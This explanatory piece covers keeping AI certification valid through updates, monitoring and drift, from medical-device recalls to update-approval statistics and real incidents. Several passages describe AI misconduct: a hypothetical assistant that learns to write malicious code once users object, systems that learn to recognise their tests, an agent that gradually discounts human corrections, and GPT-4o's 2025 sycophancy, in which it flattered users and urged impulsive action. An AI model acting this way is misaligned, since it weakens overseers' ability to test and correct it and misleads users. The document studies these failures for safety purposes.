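AI medical devices are often recalled soon after clearance, whereas failures should become more common as products age if evidence mainly went out of date with time. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 devices that the FDA had cleared. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times, and 43 per cent of these recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share reported for all devices that reached the market by the same route.

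Nearly all the AI devices had used this route, called 510(k), which does not require a new trial on patients. After adjusting for company type, year and medical specialty, the researchers found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for the others. Most recalls concerned wrong diagnoses or measurements. The researchers classified 180 of the 182 recalls as malfunctions or hazards of various kinds, and only two as changes after release.

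Early recalls do not prove that a fault was present at approval, since a device may also be used on unfamiliar kinds of patients in its first month. The recalled devices had an average of three recalls each, so the 182 recalls are not 182 separate cases. A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, makes the link between recalls and missing evidence look less certain. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8 per cent of the devices without a clinical study, compared with 2.6 per cent of those with one. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that devices with no information about a study had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

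Both studies are consistent with the view that some devices reached the market after too little testing. Making certificates expire sooner would do little about that, because an assessor who renews an approval on the same weak evidence learns nothing new. Longer trials before release or close monitoring in the first year might have caught some of the faults, though monitoring would have done so only after patients had been exposed to them.

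### Systems that learn while people use them

Most AI models do not learn from their users after release. The developer trains a model, freezes it, tests it and releases it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that freezing the model keeps the evaluation valid until the next update, because people use the same model that the evaluator tested.

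A system that keeps learning has no such fixed version. The article describes a hypothetical programming assistant that refuses to write malicious software when evaluators test it. After release, it adjusts itself according to what satisfies its users. Some users, mostly honest programmers with legitimate reasons, object to its refusals, and the assistant gradually learns to give way when people object. Six months later, the evaluation no longer describes how the assistant behaves, even though nobody attacked it or decided to change it.

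When a model learns, the new behaviour becomes part of the same weights as everything else it can do, and developers have no reliable way to remove it. A chatbot that only looks up a user's earlier conversations is easier to correct, because the underlying model stays the same and the operator can delete a harmful document. Testing a learning system more often may not be enough, because it could learn from the tests and come to recognise them.

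In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that learning of this kind had not reached the most capable models on a large scale, and probably would not for some time. The problem is therefore mostly one to prepare for. Among other things, the Initiative suggests limiting how far a system may move from the version that evaluators tested, and evaluating it again if it goes further.

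*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) extends the argument to agents that can change how they learn. A certificate covers the agent's current policy, the rule it uses to choose its actions. But its policy next month will depend on how it learns in the meantime, and good behaviour today doesn't guarantee anything about that learning.

They give the example of an agent that learns both from success at its task and from people's corrections. If it changes itself to give those corrections less and less weight, it may still pass every test of its behaviour, and even improve at its work, while people lose the ability to change it.

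This is at least as serious for continuous convergence as for certification. In the triage example, a team removes a fraction *k* of the gap each week while new disturbances add *d* points, so the gap settles at *d*/*k*. If corrections have only a fraction *b* of their former effect, the gap settles at *d*/(*kb*) instead, even though the team measures and corrects as carefully as before. With *d* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, the gap is 2 points when corrections work fully and 8 points when they have a quarter of their former effect.

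Wang and colleagues support their case with theory and a small artificial experiment, in which visible performance hardly changed while corrections became less effective. They do not claim to have confirmed the effect in systems that people use. Their remedy includes periodically giving the system a fixed batch of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes. Either approach could adopt this test, and an assessor could then certify something about how the system learns as well as how it behaves.

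### Programs that fail together

A system can also cause harm through its interactions with other systems, even when neither it nor its evidence has changed. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, regulators traced the start to an investor selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The investor's program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

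This rule makes some sense on a normal day, because heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. But the market also included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that these firms began to pass the same contracts rapidly back and forth, which raised the volume without adding real buyers. Suppose ordinary trading comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next minute. If other computers trade the same contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though there is no more genuine demand than before. The price of the index futures fell by about 3 per cent between 2.41 and 2.44 that afternoon.

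In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared trading records from the day of the crash and the three days before, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. In an earlier draft, they concluded that these firms had not triggered the crash but had made the price swings worse. An assessor who watched one of these firms' programs on an ordinary day would have seen much the same behaviour.

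The trading programs had no independent certificate, so the crash does not show that a certification scheme failed. A careful assessor might have objected to a selling rule that ignored the price. But nobody could have tested every combination. More than 15,000 accounts traded the contracts that day, which makes over 112 million pairs, before counting larger groups.

The authorities responded with a limit on the market as a whole. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes a trial rule that stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. The rule applied whichever programs caused the movement. Exchanges also cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, a form of rollback that hospitals do not have.

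In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that strong results for one AI model in a vehicle or robot do not show that the whole machine behaves correctly. They propose that each component have a written statement of the assumptions made about its inputs and what it should deliver. In Schnurr's hospital, the ward alarm's statement would describe the risk scores on which its vendor tested it. Software could then warn the hospital when the first vendor's recalibration produced scores outside that description.

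### Evidence that lasts

The test results behind a certificate can still be a good guide for years if the maker freezes the software and the hospital uses it for one narrow task on patients similar to those in the tests. The London mammography sites offer some support for this, because the software there could still rank images well even after its threshold for recalling patients had gone out of date. Lee and colleagues estimated that 91.8 per cent of AI devices would go five years without being recalled. That is encouraging, but the figure probably overstates how reliable the devices are, since a hospital that does not monitor a device may never discover its faults.

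Freezing a system can even make the evidence stronger. If a hospital uses an unchanged program 1,000 times a day and finds no failures, the 3/*n* rule puts the failure rate below 1 in 1,000 after three days and below about 1 in 120,000 after a year. These bounds are valid only if the hospital can recognise a failure. An update can invalidate some or all of this evidence, so a developer that wants long-lasting evidence has a good reason to update less often.

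It makes sense to state how long each piece of evidence should last. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wants evaluators to report "validity horizons", and Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. Under *R-BED*, evidence has a review date and sometimes a final expiry date. No authorisation may outlast the evidence it depends on.

An expiry date is a crude tool because evidence stops applying when something changes, not after a set number of months. People can order a review as soon as they notice a change, so the date is for changes that nobody notices. If these happen at random, once every *m* years on average, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*m*).

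| Average time between unnoticed changes that matter | Chance that the evidence still applies after one year | After four years | Time until the chance falls to 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 per cent | Almost none | 10 days |
| 4 years | 78 per cent | 37 per cent | 5 months |
| 20 years | 95 per cent | 82 per cent | 2 years |

A four-year certificate, the longest that a notified body can give a biometric system under the AI Act, looks reasonable in the last row and far too long in the first. Regulators rarely know *m*, but they could estimate it from how often a supplier has made unannounced updates or a hospital has replaced its scanners. The same product may also need different expiry dates for different pieces of evidence. A mathematical proof that a guard never passes on an excessive dose could stay valid as long as the guard doesn't change and the safe limit is right,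 while a flag rate from one hospital might need checking every month.

An expiry date also gives somebody a reason to reconsider the standard itself. Kalra and Paddock note that deaths on American roads fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became safer. A self-driving car that matched the 1994 rate and never changed would have been almost 60 per cent deadlier than human drivers by 2013.

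## Whether each update should need a fresh approval

A self-driving car that never changes falls behind as human drivers get safer, so its maker has to update the software. If a regulator must approve every update, people keep using the old version while they wait, even if the maker already knows how to fix its faults. If nobody has to approve updates, the software can get worse unnoticed. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* calls this dilemma "the update problem". A regulator that approves only locked medical software gives up much of the benefit of machine learning, but one that lets it keep changing may expose patients to risks that develop later.

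One compromise is to release an update automatically if it passes a test agreed in advance, as under a predetermined change control plan. Whether this protects anyone depends on what the test compares and which data it uses.

### How small losses add up

Suppose triage software catches 90 per cent of bleeds. A new version may raise fewer false alarms but miss slightly more bleeds. Refusing any loss would block many useful updates, so the regulator lets the detection rate fall by up to one percentage point with each update. After ten updates the software may catch only 80 per cent of bleeds, although every update passed. If the regulator instead compares each version with the original, no approved version can catch less than 89 per cent.

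Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep". It can happen when each new drug can be approved as long as it is not much worse than the last. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) used simulations to study whether the same could happen to medical AI under the change control plans the FDA had just proposed.

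In their set-up, the maker proposes a new version at regular intervals, and the version can differ from the old one in any way. An automatic rule then compares it with one or more earlier versions, using newly collected patient data. Write *m*ₖ(*f*) for the performance of version *f* on measure *k*, which here is either sensitivity or specificity. A new version *f*′ is an acceptable replacement for *f* if

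*m*ₖ(*f*′) ≥ *m*ₖ(*f*) − *ε* for both measures, and *m*ₖ(*f*′) > *m*ₖ(*f*) for at least one.

The allowed loss, *ε*, was five percentage points. A maker can satisfy the second condition even as performance declines, by trading one measure against the other. In the first simulation, each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that lost points alternated with each update. Each version was acceptable compared with its predecessor, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

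Feng and colleagues compared six policies. The table gives the sensitivity of the approved software, in per cent, in three of their five simulations.

| Policy | Slow decline: at the end | Quality rises and falls: at the end | Maker retrains on more data: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1 | 92.2 |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 |
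| Compare with the original | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 |
| Compare with every approved version, on a fixed error budget | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 |
| The same, but proven improvements add to the budget | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 |
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 |

Comparing each update with the latest version failed when quality declined slowly: it let through about nine updates, and sensitivity fell by seven points. It did best when quality rose and fell, presumably because versions from the falling phases were worse on both measures and so failed the second condition.

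Comparison with the original stopped the slow decline but did badly when quality rose and fell. Suppose an update raises the triage software from 90 to 95 per cent. A later version that catches only 90 per cent still matches the original, so it may pass, and patients lose the five-point gain. Comparing each new version with every approved version keeps the software from falling far below its starting point and also protects later improvements.

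### A budget for bad approvals

The two policies with error budgets also limit how often chance lets a bad version through. They count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with at least one previously approved version. The fixed-budget policy caps the expected number of bad approvals in any window of recent rounds. Feng and colleagues set this cap at 0.2 in 15 rounds. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again once the test drops out of the window. If the maker proposes one version per round and the policy divides the budget evenly, each test can have about a 1.3 per cent chance of passing a bad version, instead of the usual 5 per cent.

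The other policy caps the number of bad approvals relative to the number of proven improvements. A maker whose product keeps getting better is therefore allowed more bad approvals and can update faster.

This caution can delay improvements. When the maker retrained on more and more data, nearly all the updates were good, and approving everything gave patients better software sooner. All the policies that allowed updates ended at about 95 per cent sensitivity, but along the way the budgeted policies averaged about ten points lower than approving everything. Never updating was far worse than any of these policies.

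The budgets also depend on fairly stable conditions. In another simulation, where the ranking of the versions kept changing, the fixed-budget policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3 per cent, against 77.3 per cent for software that nobody updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem, because the earlier guarantees hold only if the data distribution stays the same. All these results come from simulations, so they show how the policies can fail but not how often makers propose bad updates. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts fully review the software every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic rule.

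### Twenty harmful candidates

Suppose each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing a harmful update. If the maker proposes 20 harmful updates and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. The calculation is the same as for false alerts from 20 monthly measurements, but here the mistake puts a worse product into use. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a search through 100 harmful updates. Tests at the 5 per cent level passed at least one in 97.5 per cent of trials. Dividing the 5 per cent among the 100 updates cut this to 3 per cent.

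The odds are worse still if the test only checks for signs of harm. Zhang and colleagues describe an update that loses 20 points when the limit is five, in a test so small that its standard error is 10 points. A rule that releases the update unless the test proves harm would release it 56 per cent of the time. A rule that requires proof that the loss is within the limit would release it less than once in 1,000 times. Under the first rule, a maker can improve its chances of getting such an update released by testing on fewer patients.

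But the stricter rule can reject good updates. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on software that reads handwritten digits, it rejected updates that averaged 95.7 per cent accuracy and kept the old version, which had 94.8 per cent. There were only 35 to 37 test images of each digit, too few to prove that the software had not become noticeably worse at reading any digit.

The maker of a product with a long life cannot say how many updates it will propose. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, get round this with an error budget that never runs out. Update number *r* receives the share

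*δ*ᵣ = 6*δ*/(π²*r*²)

of a total risk *δ*. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the shares add up to *δ* however many updates follow. If *δ* is 0.4 per cent, the first update gets 0.24 per cent and the tenth gets 0.0024 per cent.

This approach was tested on an AI agent that decides whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference product. A language model proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. Without checks, the agent's rate of false claims reached 9.8 per cent, against a target of 5 per cent. With the budget and newly simulated data for each update, the rate never exceeded 4.5 per cent in the simulated conditions used for testing. A hospital would find this hard to copy, because it cannot simulate brain scans with bleeds as easily as statisticians can simulate a drug study.

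### Using the same test cases again

When fresh cases are scarce, a developer may test every update on the same 100 scans. Any such set has quirks. For example, the patients with bleeds may have been lying slightly to the left in the scanner. If an update happens to exploit this, it passes, which encourages the developer to make more changes like it. After several rounds, the software does better on those 100 scans and worse on other patients' scans, even if the developer has never looked at the test scans.

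Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), who include FDA researchers, simulated such a developer in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. They started with the best possible model, so every change would make it worse. The developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 cases and learned only whether each had passed. When a change passed, the developer pushed further in the same direction. At least one worse version passed in 75 per cent of the runs. By the end, the AUC had risen by at least 0.02 according to the tests, but on average it had actually fallen by 0.025.

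This developer was trying to exploit the test, but an ordinary search for improvements can have a similar effect. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose changes to a program that classifies types of forest, in runs of 200 rounds. One simple rule kept the best-scoring candidate if it beat the current version. In 30 runs that each reused 2,000 test cases, this rule accepted about 390 updates, of which 75 brought no real improvement. With 10,000 test cases, it accepted about 426 updates, of which 71 brought no real improvement.

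Even so, the programs chosen by this rule ended up as good as those chosen by a much stricter method, because later gains made up for the mistakes. That may satisfy a developer who cares only about the final program, but a hospital has less reason to accept it, because patients depend on every version in between.

A small apparent gain from an update is more likely to be false than a large one. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, examined updates on five collections of prediction tasks, some of them clinical. Of the updates that seemed to gain half a point or less, 38 to 64 per cent were no better on new data, compared with at most 4 per cent of those that seemed to gain more than two points. A maker can avoid many false improvements by choosing the update on one part of its data, judging it on another, and ignoring small gains.

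If a maker has to reuse test cases, it helps to tell the developers only whether an update passed. With two possible answers each time, 15 updates can produce at most 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 situations in which the developers might propose a version. An assessor can divide the error budget among all of them, but dividing it equally makes each test very strict. In a simulation where most updates were good, only two of them passed on average. Feng and colleagues raised this to 5.5 by asking the developer to write down an update plan beforehand and accounting for how closely each real update resembled the planned one.

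### Hospitals that waited for a patch

Security patches are the hardest case for a rule that every change needs approval, because attackers can exploit a flaw while its patch awaits approval. In 2009, researchers tracking Conficker, a worm that spreads between Windows computers, found it on 344 hospital workstations that doctors used to view medical scans. According to *Conficker worm hits hospital devices* (2009), Microsoft had released a patch the previous October. But the manufacturer said that FDA rules required 90 days' notice before anybody could patch the machines. Rodney Joffe, one of the researchers, raised the case before a committee of the US Congress, and CBS News reported the 90-day wait as a legal requirement.

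There may have been no such rule. The head of product security at Philips, another maker of medical equipment, called the claim "misinformation" in AuntMinnie's *Conficker worm highlights PACS cybersecurity issues* and said that the FDA required no 90-day notice for safety or security changes. By June, about 50 of the workstations were still sending out the worm's signals, and the manufacturer had not warned any of the hospitals that the researchers contacted. The case is weaker evidence against approval rules than the early reports suggested, but it does show that a company that is unsure of the rules, or finds them convenient, can use them as a reason to wait.

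The Philips executive also gave a good reason for some delay. If a patch breaks a heart-imaging system while a doctor is threading a tube into a patient's heart, the patient could be harmed. Infections can also disrupt care. Scientific American's *A New Cyber Concern* reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs had recorded 327 infections of medical devices since 2009. None harmed a patient, but one spread through an entire sleep laboratory, which had to reschedule everybody.

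DNV, itself a product certifier, describes conventional cybersecurity certification on its *CertifAI* page as static, lengthy and badly matched to modern software. It is also helping to develop tools for continuous recertification and could gain business from them. The mismatch is larger in defence. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) contrasts equipment that armies buy over decades with AI models that may have to change within hours.

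A patch that is not supposed to change the results needs a much simpler test than a retrained model. The maker can run the old and new versions on 10,000 stored scans and compare their outputs. If all the outputs match, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000 for the share of similar scans on which the versions differ. The scans don't need diagnoses, and the maker can reuse them for every patch, provided nobody has adjusted the patch to fit them. The maker still has to check that the patched machine starts, runs at normal speed and stays connected. Meanwhile, the hospital can disconnect the machine from the rest of the network.

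### Keeping the original version

Under certification, the assessor should keep a working copy of the original version as well as its test score. Suppose the original caught 90 per cent of bleeds when the assessor approved it, and the latest version catches 86 per cent of this year's. The update may be worse, or this year's bleeds may be harder to see. Running both versions on the same new scans would help the assessor tell which. If the original also catches 86 per cent, refusing the update would not help, though the hospital may still need to restrict the software because its accuracy is outside the acceptable range. The assessor should also run the best version approved so far, so that the maker cannot give up earlier gains.

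An assessor can keep its test scans secret, but they become less useful as makers learn from each result. The assessor therefore needs a steady supply of new scans, and somebody has to pay radiologists to establish the diagnoses.

Continuous convergence has the advantage of producing new cases every day, but the team may be tempted to compare each month only with the one before. A fall of 0.2 points a month looks like noise, but it adds up to 2.4 points in a year. The team therefore also needs to keep the original version running in the background on a sample of current scans. It also needs to separate the scans it uses to choose a correction from those it uses to judge the result. This is harder when the same few people do both jobs, so a hospital might ask a colleague outside the team to hold the second set.

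## Whether monitoring can catch and correct failures in time

A hospital that keeps the original version of its triage software running in the background can find out that an update has made triage worse, but by then some patients will have waited too long for a radiologist. Supporters of continuous convergence expect a team to notice and correct such a fault before it does much harm. Critics expect the team to notice it late, or to notice it quickly and then work for weeks on a fix that fails. Which side is right depends on the system, and a rough calculation can often show this in advance.

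### The harm done before a correction

The harm that a fault causes before somebody corrects it is approximately

extra harm = rise in error rate × cases per day × (detection delay + correction time).

The detection delay runs from the start of the fault until somebody has enough evidence to act. The correction time runs from then until the system is back in its acceptable range.

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a day and its error rate rises from 2 to 4 per cent, which means 20 extra errors a day. The team can't see the error rate directly. It has to check a sample of cases and decide whether the sample contains more errors than bad luck would explain. A common choice is a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 90 per cent power. Such a test has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm when nothing is wrong, and a 90 per cent chance of noticing a real rise of the given size.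 If *p*₀ is the old error rate and *p*₁ the new one, the number of cases the team must check is about

*n* = [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 1.282 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]².

The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 are the normal distribution values for the 5 and 90 per cent. For a rise from 2 to 4 per cent, *n* is about 580.

At 50 cases a day, the team needs about 12 days to check 580. If each result arrives 30 days late and the correction takes another 7 days, the fault lasts about 49 days and causes 980 extra errors. The table compares this with two other arrangements.

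| Arrangement | How long the fault lasts | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|
| Check every case, with results at once | 8 days | 160 |
| Check 50 cases a day, with results 30 days late | 49 days | 980 |
| Reassess the system once a year | 190 days on average | 3,800 |

The last row assumes that the assessor finds the fault on the first visit after it begins, on average half a year later. Continuous convergence therefore does much better than a yearly reassessment, even when results arrive slowly. But the formula leaves out the faults that a good test before release would have caught before they did any harm, whereas even the fastest monitoring in the table lets 160 errors through.

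In the middle row, the team spends 37 of the 49 days waiting for results or making the correction. Checking twice as many cases would save only about 6 days, while getting results in 15 days instead of 30 would save 15. A hospital with money for one improvement should probably spend it on faster results.

A larger rise is easier to spot but does more damage each day. The figures below are for the same 50 checks a day and the same delays.

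| Error rate rises from 2 per cent to | Checked cases needed | How long the fault lasts | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 per cent | 7,400 | 185 days | 925 |
| 4 per cent | 580 | 49 days | 980 |
| 10 per cent | 60 | 38 days | 3,050 |

The smallest rise does nearly as much harm as the doubling because it goes unnoticed for much longer. In the last row, the team has enough cases after just over a day, so nearly all the harm comes from the 37 days of waiting and correcting.

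By the formula, reducing the number of cases a fault affects also limits harm, even if the team finds the fault no faster. If the maker first releases an update to 5 per cent of cases and the team checks all of them, the team still checks 50 cases a day and takes 49 days to find the fault. But the fault now causes one extra error a day, so the total is 49 instead of 980. Good updates also reach most people weeks later, however. A gradual release can't help with a fault caused by a change in the system's surroundings, such as a new scanner, because that fault affects every case the scanner produces.

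### Twelve extra failures

Rare harms are much harder to monitor. If a harm doubles from 1 in 100,000 cases to 2 in 100,000, the team must check about 1.2 million cases to detect the change. That would take some 65 years at 50 cases a day, and more than three years even if the team checked all 1,000 of each day's cases.

To detect that a small failure rate has doubled, checkers have to see about 24 failures where they expected 12, however rare the failures are. The number of extra failures they see, *n*(*p*₁ − *p*₀), is therefore about 12. A team that checks one case in 20 will miss most of the harm while it gathers this evidence, since about 240 extra failures occur for every 12 it sees. A company can tolerate that if each failure is a misfiled invoice, but if each is a death, even 12 are too many, and perfect checking would not reduce the number needed to detect the change.

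Teams sometimes act without waiting for a statistical test. One missed bleed may be reason enough if it has an obvious cause, such as a broken connection. Teams can also track a leading indicator. For example, a self-driving car that enters a closed lane usually hits nobody, but the operator can count such entries long before it could measure a change in deaths.

### Testing again every week

The calculation so far assumes that the team runs one test, using only cases from after the fault began. But the team doesn't know when a fault will begin, so it has to keep testing. If it tests its latest results every week at the 5 per cent level, it can expect two or three false alarms a year from a healthy system.

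The remedy is a stricter threshold, as with tests of many updates. If the team divides the 5 per cent threshold among the year's 52 tests, each test has a threshold of about 0.1 per cent, and the team needs about 1,170 checked cases instead of 580. In the example, the fault lasts about 60 days instead of 49 and causes about 1,200 extra errors, plus any that occur while the team waits for the next weekly test.

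A cumulative sum chart usually does better than separate tests. It keeps a running score that rises with each error and falls slightly with each correct result, but never drops below zero. It raises an alarm when the score passes a limit. The team has to choose that limit, but it does not have to guess when the fault started.

A badly chosen alert threshold can make a monitor useless. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, simulated 17 AI agents at a financial institution and monitored them for changes in their reasoning. With one simple method of setting the threshold, the monitor flagged about 90 per cent of the healthy agents in the highest-risk tier because of the size of the samples rather than the agents' behaviour. When the threshold came from the same calculation that the live monitor used, the monitor flagged every agent that had drifted and none of the healthy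 ones. Drifted and healthy agents are unlikely to be so easy to tell apart in real use.

### Outcomes that are hard to observe

All these calculations assume that a checker can tell whether a case went wrong. Ordinary software often crashes or displays an error when it fails, but an AI model can give worse answers while everything seems to work. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* that standard measures such as memory use can stay normal throughout. Somebody has to check the answers against information about what is true, and that information may be late, distorted or expensive to get.

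The simplest problem is that results arrive late. A woman whose cancer the mammography software missed may not find out until her next screening, years later. A bank may wait a year or more to learn that a borrower can't repay. Until then, its repayment records cover loans that an earlier version of the software approved. The bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it could turn away thousands of reliable borrowers without seeing an error.

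When the real outcome takes a long time to appear, teams can monitor an earlier sign. A bank can count missed payments in the first two months, and a hospital can ask a second radiologist to read a sample of scans the same day. But the early sign must keep predicting the real outcome. If the bank starts offering a three-month payment holiday, missed payments will fall even though the loans are no safer.

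Treatment can also prevent the event that the software predicted, which makes a correct alert look false. Suppose a sepsis model raises an alert for 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors act on the alerts and prevent 20 of those cases. The hospital's records now show 20 cases of sepsis among 100 alerts, so the alerts appear to be right 20% of the time instead of 40%. If the hospital then raises the alarm threshold to reduce these apparent false alarms, doctors will no longer be warned about some patients whose sepsis they could have prevented.

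The hospital could avoid this distortion by running the model without showing doctors the alerts, but then it would be withholding warnings that might help. Withholding them is easier to defend for a few weeks before the launch than for years afterwards. Alternatively, doctors can review a sample of patients' notes and judge whether each patient was developing sepsis when the alert came, though this is slower and less certain than using a recorded diagnosis.

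Expert reviewers are expensive, so many developers ask another AI model to check the answers, but these AI judges also make mistakes. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) gave four language models 49 prompts and responses to judge against criteria such as EU law on AI and data protection. The models agreed with the annotated answers between 51.5 and 69.1 per cent of the time. The lower figure is close to what random guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no checklist. Changing the order of the questions cut one judge's agreement by up to 25 percentage points. All four models were small enough to run on a laptop, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

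A mediocre AI judge can still be useful if it is fast. Suppose it flags 80 per cent of errors and 10 per cent of correct cases. When the true error rate rises from 2 to 4 per cent, the share of cases it flags rises only from 11.4 to 12.8 per cent. The team needs about 4,600 judged cases to notice this, eight times as many as with perfect checks. But the judge can read all 1,000 cases every day, so the team has enough after 5 days. If the correction takes another 7 days, the fault lasts 12 days and causes about 240 extra errors, far fewer than with accurate reviewers who check 50 cases a day and report a month later.

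This works only while the judge stays the same. If an update makes it mark 12 per cent of correct cases instead of 10, the share of marked cases rises to 13.4 per cent, and a healthy system looks worse than the one whose error rate doubled. A few human checks each day on cases the judge has already marked would help the team tell a change in the judge from a rise in the system's error rate.

Little of this evidence comes from systems in real use. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of how developers put responsible AI into practice, and found that many proposed a design or prototype but fewer tested one in realistic conditions. Some of the better evidence about real delays comes from companies' own reports on what went wrong, but companies have reasons to present their conduct favourably and can't report faults they never noticed.

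### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

One such report, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how an update made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which looked good, and let a small number of users try the new version, which they seemed to like. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks, and it decided to trust the users' reaction over the testers' impression.

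OpenAI began to release the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

That is a quick correction by most standards, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had led one in 100,000 of them to do something harmful, that would be 5,000 people. The real number is unknown. Correcting failures quickly is not enough to make monitoring safe for a product this large. With a slower release, fewer users would have received the update before it was corrected, which would have reduced the harm proportionately.

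A slower release might not have revealed the fault, however. OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group, who rated it favorably because people often like flattery. That preference may also have helped cause the fault, because the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

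Supporters of either model can cite this case. The tests before release missed the fault, and feedback from real use revealed it within three days. But people at OpenAI had noticed something before release, and an assessor with the power to block the release might have listened to them. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the measurements look good, and will add tests for sycophancy.

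### Three faults in Claude

Later the same year, Anthropic took longer to find a set of faults in Claude, its family of AI models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three errors in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Began | Fix or rollback began | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers meant for much longer texts | 5 August | 4 September | 30 |
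| A wrong setting produced stray characters, such as Thai letters in English answers | 25 August | 2 September | 8 |
| New code triggered a hidden bug in how the model picks its next word | 25 August | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | 10 and 18 |

The first fault initially affected only 0.8 per cent of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to the way they spread work among servers, which sent many more requests to the wrong place. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 per cent of requests. Even if the average from 29 August to 4 September was only half of that, the fault affected more than twice as many requests in those six days as in the previous 24. Finding it before 29 August would have prevented most of the damage. The harm formula assumes that a fault raises the error rate by a constant amount, so it can make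 a small fault look safer than it is.

Users had begun to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports became more frequent. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited access to conversations that users had not reported, so engineers had trouble finding examples to study. Because the three faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different machines, the reports did not point to a single cause.

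The third fault came from an attempted repair. In December 2024, engineers found that their software sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. In August they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had solved the underlying problem. Removing it exposed a deeper bug. A team that often corrects its system will sometimes cause a fault this way, which is another reason to measure again after each correction.

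The 12 September entry in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, says that the company had found and dealt with each cause. One fix was still rolling out to customers who use Claude through other companies' platforms. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use, which might have caught the misdirected requests. Certifying the model would not have helped much, because the faults were in the servers and software around it.

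### Waymo's freeway problem

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has had more trouble correcting failures than detecting them. It began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing these events the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had changed its procedures for closures.

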